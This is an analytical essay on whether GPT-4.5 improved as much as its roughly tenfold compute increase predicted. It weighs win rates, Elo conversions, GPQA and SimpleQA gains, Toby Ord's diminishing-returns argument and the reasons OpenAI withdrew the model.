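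Much of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-4.5 with newer and cheaper models than the original GPT-4, often on tasks that those models already did well, so it had little to do with the compute trend. A few of the critics' arguments are relevant to the trend, but one of them is hard to test with any benchmark.

### Side-by-side comparisons

Karpathy had access to GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release. In notes that Willison quoted, he recalled a hackathon two years earlier where he and others had looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but "slam dunk" examples were hard to find. With GPT-4.5, he felt he was back at that hackathon. He wrote, "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", but not in ways that were easy to point to.

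Karpathy was comparing the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 with the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was also about half a generation. If both steps felt the same, GPT-4.5 improved as much as expected. Willison instead took Karpathy's comments to mean that the improvements were limited for a tenfold rise in compute.

Karpathy also ran a public vote on GPT-4.5's and GPT-4o's answers to five prompts, and voters preferred GPT-4o's answer on four of them. Some fans of GPT-4.5 blamed the voters' taste in writing. But Mowshowitz, who liked GPT-4.5, picked GPT-4o's answer on three of the five prompts, though he thought both answers were bad in those three cases.

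Five prompts are too few to compare the models reliably. If most voters preferred GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of all prompts, GPT-4o would still win at least four rounds out of five about 11% of the time. More voters wouldn't help, because they would all judge the same five pairs of answers.

In a larger comparison run by OpenAI, the company's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63.2% of professional queries and on about 57% of queries in each of two other categories. GPT-4.5 was also popular on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that it topped several rankings there, while xAI's Grok-3 tied for first place overall. Karpathy was wary of the site by then because he thought laboratories had started to train their models to win its votes.

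So the larger samples favored GPT-4.5, by a margin that many people found unimpressive.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate of 57% sounds close to a tie, but it can describe several quite different models. One possibility is that GPT-4.5 gave a clearly better answer to some share *s* of the prompts, and that the two answers to each remaining prompt were so alike that testers picked at random. The win rate *w* is then

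$$w = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 2w - 1$$

and a win rate of 57% means that GPT-4.5 was clearly better on 14% of prompts. Another possibility is that it was slightly better on all of them. It could also have been much better on 57% and much worse on 43%. The win rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

The table below converts the same win rates into leads on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, using the formula 400 × log₁₀(*w*/(1−*w*)), where *w* is the win rate. The last row uses the win rate from OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

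| Comparison | Win rate | Elo lead | Share of prompts clearly better, if the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, other two categories | about 57% | 48–49 | 14% |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, professional queries | 63.2% | 94 | 26% |
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 70.2% | 149 | 40% |

The podcaster Nathan Labenz made this comparison on launch day to argue that people were underrating GPT-4.5's 63% win rate. Even GPT-4, which is widely remembered as a great leap, lost about 30% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5.

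A win rate also depends heavily on the prompts. If GPT-4o's answer to a question is already about as good as anyone could want, GPT-4.5 can't get more than half the votes on it, however much extra pretraining it had. Mowshowitz wanted the test repeated with a third option, "about the same", or without the questions that GPT-4o already answers well. Either change would distinguish a small improvement on all prompts from a large one on a few hard prompts.

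Testers also vote on style. In one example from OpenAI's launch post, a user says they are having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5's reply is a few sympathetic sentences and a question about whether the user wants to talk or be distracted. OpenAI considers this short reply better than one with a six-point list of advice. Someone who wanted a study plan would disagree, and neither vote would measure which model has more knowledge.

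For these reasons, the win rates are good evidence that most people wouldn't often notice the change of model in ordinary use. They are of little use for judging whether GPT-4.5 followed the compute trend, because OpenAI gave no results for models of other sizes on the same prompts. Without those results, there's no expected win rate to compare with the 57% or the 63%.

### Lower loss without more usefulness

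The fullest argument that GPT-4.5 fell short came eight months after its release. Ord (2025) suggested in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. One reader asked what supported his view that pretraining had also stalled, and GPT-4.5 became a main piece of evidence in the discussion that followed.

Toby Ord thought that each tenfold increase in compute now brought less practical benefit than the previous few had, though he had no reason to think that loss had departed from the scaling law's trend. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, he guessed that compute scaling as a whole would be "maybe half as big a deal" in future.

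Ord imagined a model trained on Wikipedia plus an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss, or prediction error, would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would hardly become more useful. He thinks something similar has happened with real models, because those at GPT-4's level have already trained on most books ever written, and the remaining text, such as Reddit comments, adds little.

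This is a real possibility, and it would explain how OpenAI's forecast could come true while users were unimpressed. But the example works only if the text used to measure loss also contains many nursery rhymes. OpenAI prefers to measure loss on its own private code, and training on more Reddit comments wouldn't lower that loss much. OpenAI also appears to have made the model much larger, and under the Chinchilla formula that brings most of the expected gain even without more training text.

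GPT-4.5's test results partly fit Ord's account. Its big gain on SimpleQA arguably fits, because few people ever need to know facts such as who won an engineering award in 2010. Its gain on graduate-level science questions is harder to dismiss as trivia, although post-training may have produced part of it.

A commenter called Peter replied that a model has to learn something about the world to predict text about it. He accepted that average internet text may bring diminishing returns for many practical uses, but disagreed that this meant scaling was finished, since developers were already moving to better data, including synthetic data.

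Settling this would require two large models trained with the same compute on different mixtures of text, and a way to measure how useful each one is. Until someone publishes such a comparison, Ord's explanation is plausible but unproven. It is also the only cause he argues for that would weaken the returns from further pretraining.

### The missing new benchmarks

Ord also compared how people reacted to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, he wrote, "people were losing their minds about it", and researchers needed entirely new benchmarks to measure its abilities. He saw nothing like that for GPT-4.5, whose improvement over GPT-4 seemed to amount to "climbing about half of one benchmark".

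Ord remembers GPT-4's launch very differently from Karpathy, who struggled to find prompts where the new model was clearly better. Both may be right, because a model can astonish people on a few hard tasks and still be difficult to tell apart from its predecessor on ordinary ones.

"Half of one benchmark" fairly describes GPT-4.5's progress on GPQA, where Epoch AI's scores rise from 31% for GPT-4 to 69% for GPT-4.5, and guessing gets 25%. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would look much smaller on that test. If GPT-3.5 did no worse than guessing, the gain was at most 6 points, or 14 using the highest published score for GPT-4. Ord acknowledged that benchmarks are replaced as models improve, so there's rarely one that covers both steps, and he called the evidence "subjective and disputable". Peter's counterexample, a tenfold rise on SWE-bench, doesn't help, because most of that rise came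 from better software around the model.

Whether a model needs new benchmarks depends on how far ahead of other models it is, and GPT-4 was well ahead when it was released. GPT-4.5 came out after o1 and o3-mini, which already beat it in mathematics and science, so any test hard enough for them was hard enough for GPT-4.5. Even if its gain over GPT-4 had been twice as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, it might not have required new benchmarks.

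Some of the model's defenders argued that it needed new tests and never got them. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, thought OpenAI should have measured critical thinking and idea generation, where he believed GPT-4.5 was strong. Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" and spoke of "a different kind of intelligence". The defenders may be partly right, since many regular users praised its writing and its judgment in long conversations, but nobody can confirm those strengths without measuring them. Karpathy worried that informal impressions, including his own, suffered from small samples and from people finding what they expected.

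### Which model to compare it with

In another reply to Ord, the commenter Noah Birnbaum quoted an argument that Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the same forums, had made before GPT-5 came out. Nesov called GPT-4.5 "very impressive compared to the actual original GPT-4" and thought it looked weak only beside more recent models. He estimated that some of those had used about four times GPT-4's compute, and that others were smaller models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4.5. On these estimates, users in February 2025 saw something closer to a threefold increase in compute than a tenfold one. Epoch AI lends this some support, since it thinks most leading models after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

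Readers had the same argument in the comments on Mowshowitz's article, *On GPT-4.5*. One preferred the original GPT-4 as the baseline, especially for matters of taste, because OpenAI had optimized later versions for speed, price and benchmarks. Another replied that a large jump from the original GPT-4 "would remain salient to me", and that no such jump was salient.

Nesov is right about why the step felt small, but most of the improvement over GPT-4 can't have already appeared in OpenAI's intermediate GPT models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 is less than half of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude models probably did the most to make GPT-4.5 seem unimpressive. A customer who had been using o1 since December had already seen a more capable system, and GPT-4.5 was worse than o1 on many tasks.

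Nesov's comparison is a good answer to people who said that GPT-4.5 had barely improved on the original GPT-4 from 2023. But better methods also account for part of that gain, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the extra compute contributed, which was Ord's question.

### Whether one step can reveal a slowdown

Nesov also thought GPT-4.5 was too small a step to show where scaling was heading. He expected compute to reach 1,700 to 3,500 times GPT-4's level by 2028–2030, and didn't find it convincing to judge scaling up to that level from an increase of about three times. Another commenter, Sharmake, estimated that GPT-4.5 used 15 times GPT-4's compute, but he also considered this a small step because the "wow moments" of GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from hundredfold increases. He blamed the disappointment on OpenAI's failure to deliver the compute it had promised.

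Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o can't distinguish a gentle slowdown in the returns from extra compute from no slowdown, because GPT-4o's compute is too uncertain, but it might reveal a sharp one. If returns had halved, the expected gain on GPQA would have been 5 to 9 points instead of 9 to 17. GPT-4.5 gained 18 to 21, so returns on this exam hadn't halved unless better post-training supplied more than half of that gain. On SWE-bench, however, the model gained 7 points, which is within the range of about 5 to 10 expected if returns had halved.

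### Why OpenAI gave it up

Ord gave most weight to how OpenAI treated the model. The company called it a research preview and said at launch that it was "not a replacement for GPT‑4o". OpenAI was already considering whether to keep offering the model to developers, and withdrew it from them within five months. Gwern's *‘GPT-4.5’ directory* also lists a notice that the model was removed from the menu on ChatGPT's website. OpenAI's treatment of the model, together with the earlier leaks about Orion, persuaded Ord that the company hadn't thought much of its most expensive model.

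Price alone could explain much of this reaction. Willison paid $2.11 to have GPT-4.5 summarize a long online discussion, and the summary took 154 seconds. The same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz replied that two dollars is almost nothing to a person who will read the answer and act on it. Altman said that users had never written so passionately to ask OpenAI to keep a model. But a developer who sends a million such requests would need a large improvement to justify paying 27 times as much.

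Ord then posed a dilemma about post-training, which had greatly improved GPT-4 after its release:

- *OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same improvements.* Then the comparison with later versions of GPT-4 is fair, and the tenfold compute "really does add little".
- *OpenAI did not.* Then the company must have thought its largest model wasn't worth the effort.

OpenAI described the two models' post-training as similar, which suggests the first case. If so, GPT-4o is the fair comparison, and "little" is the wrong word for gains of 24 points on SimpleQA and 18 on GPQA, though it fits the 57% win rates better.

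Even with similar methods, OpenAI may have put less work into post-training GPT-4.5 than its earlier models. It had been refining GPT-4 and its successors for almost two years. One early user, Tal Delbari, called GPT-4.5 "undercooked" and thought the post-training team hadn't had as much time to polish it. Mowshowitz preferred to call GPT-4o "overbaked". If Delbari was right, GPT-4.5's scores understate what its pretraining could have supported.

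In September 2025 Epoch AI offered an explanation of the second case that could hold even if OpenAI wasn't disappointed. The post-training methods behind reasoning models had made extra pretraining a worse use of money. In Epoch AI's round numbers, a developer could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in either case. The saving varies with the benchmark, and the figures leave out the cost of experiments.

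At those prices, a company should choose the smaller model even if the larger one improved as much as the scaling law predicted. Peter made the same point to Ord, asking why anyone would expect OpenAI not to invest in the method with the better return. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.5 was poor value by mid-2025, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the model improved as much as predicted.

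OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because the model has to work through huge numbers of practice tasks, so experiments on a larger model take more time and compute. Good practice data was also scarce. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August. This explanation is inference by outsiders, but it fits what OpenAI released and when.

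Ord had anticipated part of this answer. If a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have been too slow or used too much compute, he wrote, "then these are big flaws with scaling up larger models". GPT-4.5 was already slow without reasoning, taking 112 seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle for Willison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were 10 to 20 times as long with reasoning. If reasoning had lengthened GPT-4.5's answers by the same factor, the pelican would have taken 19 to 37 minutes.

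Nesov considered this a temporary hardware problem. He guessed that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters, which need 7 terabytes of memory at one byte each. The best Nvidia servers widely available until then had 1.5 terabytes, so a model that size had to run across at least five of them, which slows it down. The racks Nvidia's customers were starting to install in 2025 have 13.7 terabytes, enough to hold the whole model. Ord's objection was fair for a company choosing what to sell in 2025, but it should weaken as these racks become more common.

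A shortage of chips also limited what OpenAI could try next. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step on the old schedule, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He thought that tying up around half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", since it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. So it made sense for OpenAI to stop at GPT-4.5's scale for a while, whatever it thought of the returns to scaling.

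Ord pointed out elsewhere that the cheaper route, reinforcement learning, has a drawback. It works on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and developers apply it mostly to skills the industry cares about, so he concludes that benchmark progress has become less representative of how good models are at everything else. This weakens his own case on GPT-4.5. If o1's lead in mathematics exaggerates its general usefulness, critics who compared GPT-4.5 with o1 on mathematics tests were too hard on it.

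Epoch AI expected the pause in pretraining to be short and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In its data on model counts, it lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If developers disclose enough about those runs, researchers will be able to fit a compute trend to models around GPT-4.5's scale instead of extrapolating from much smaller ones.
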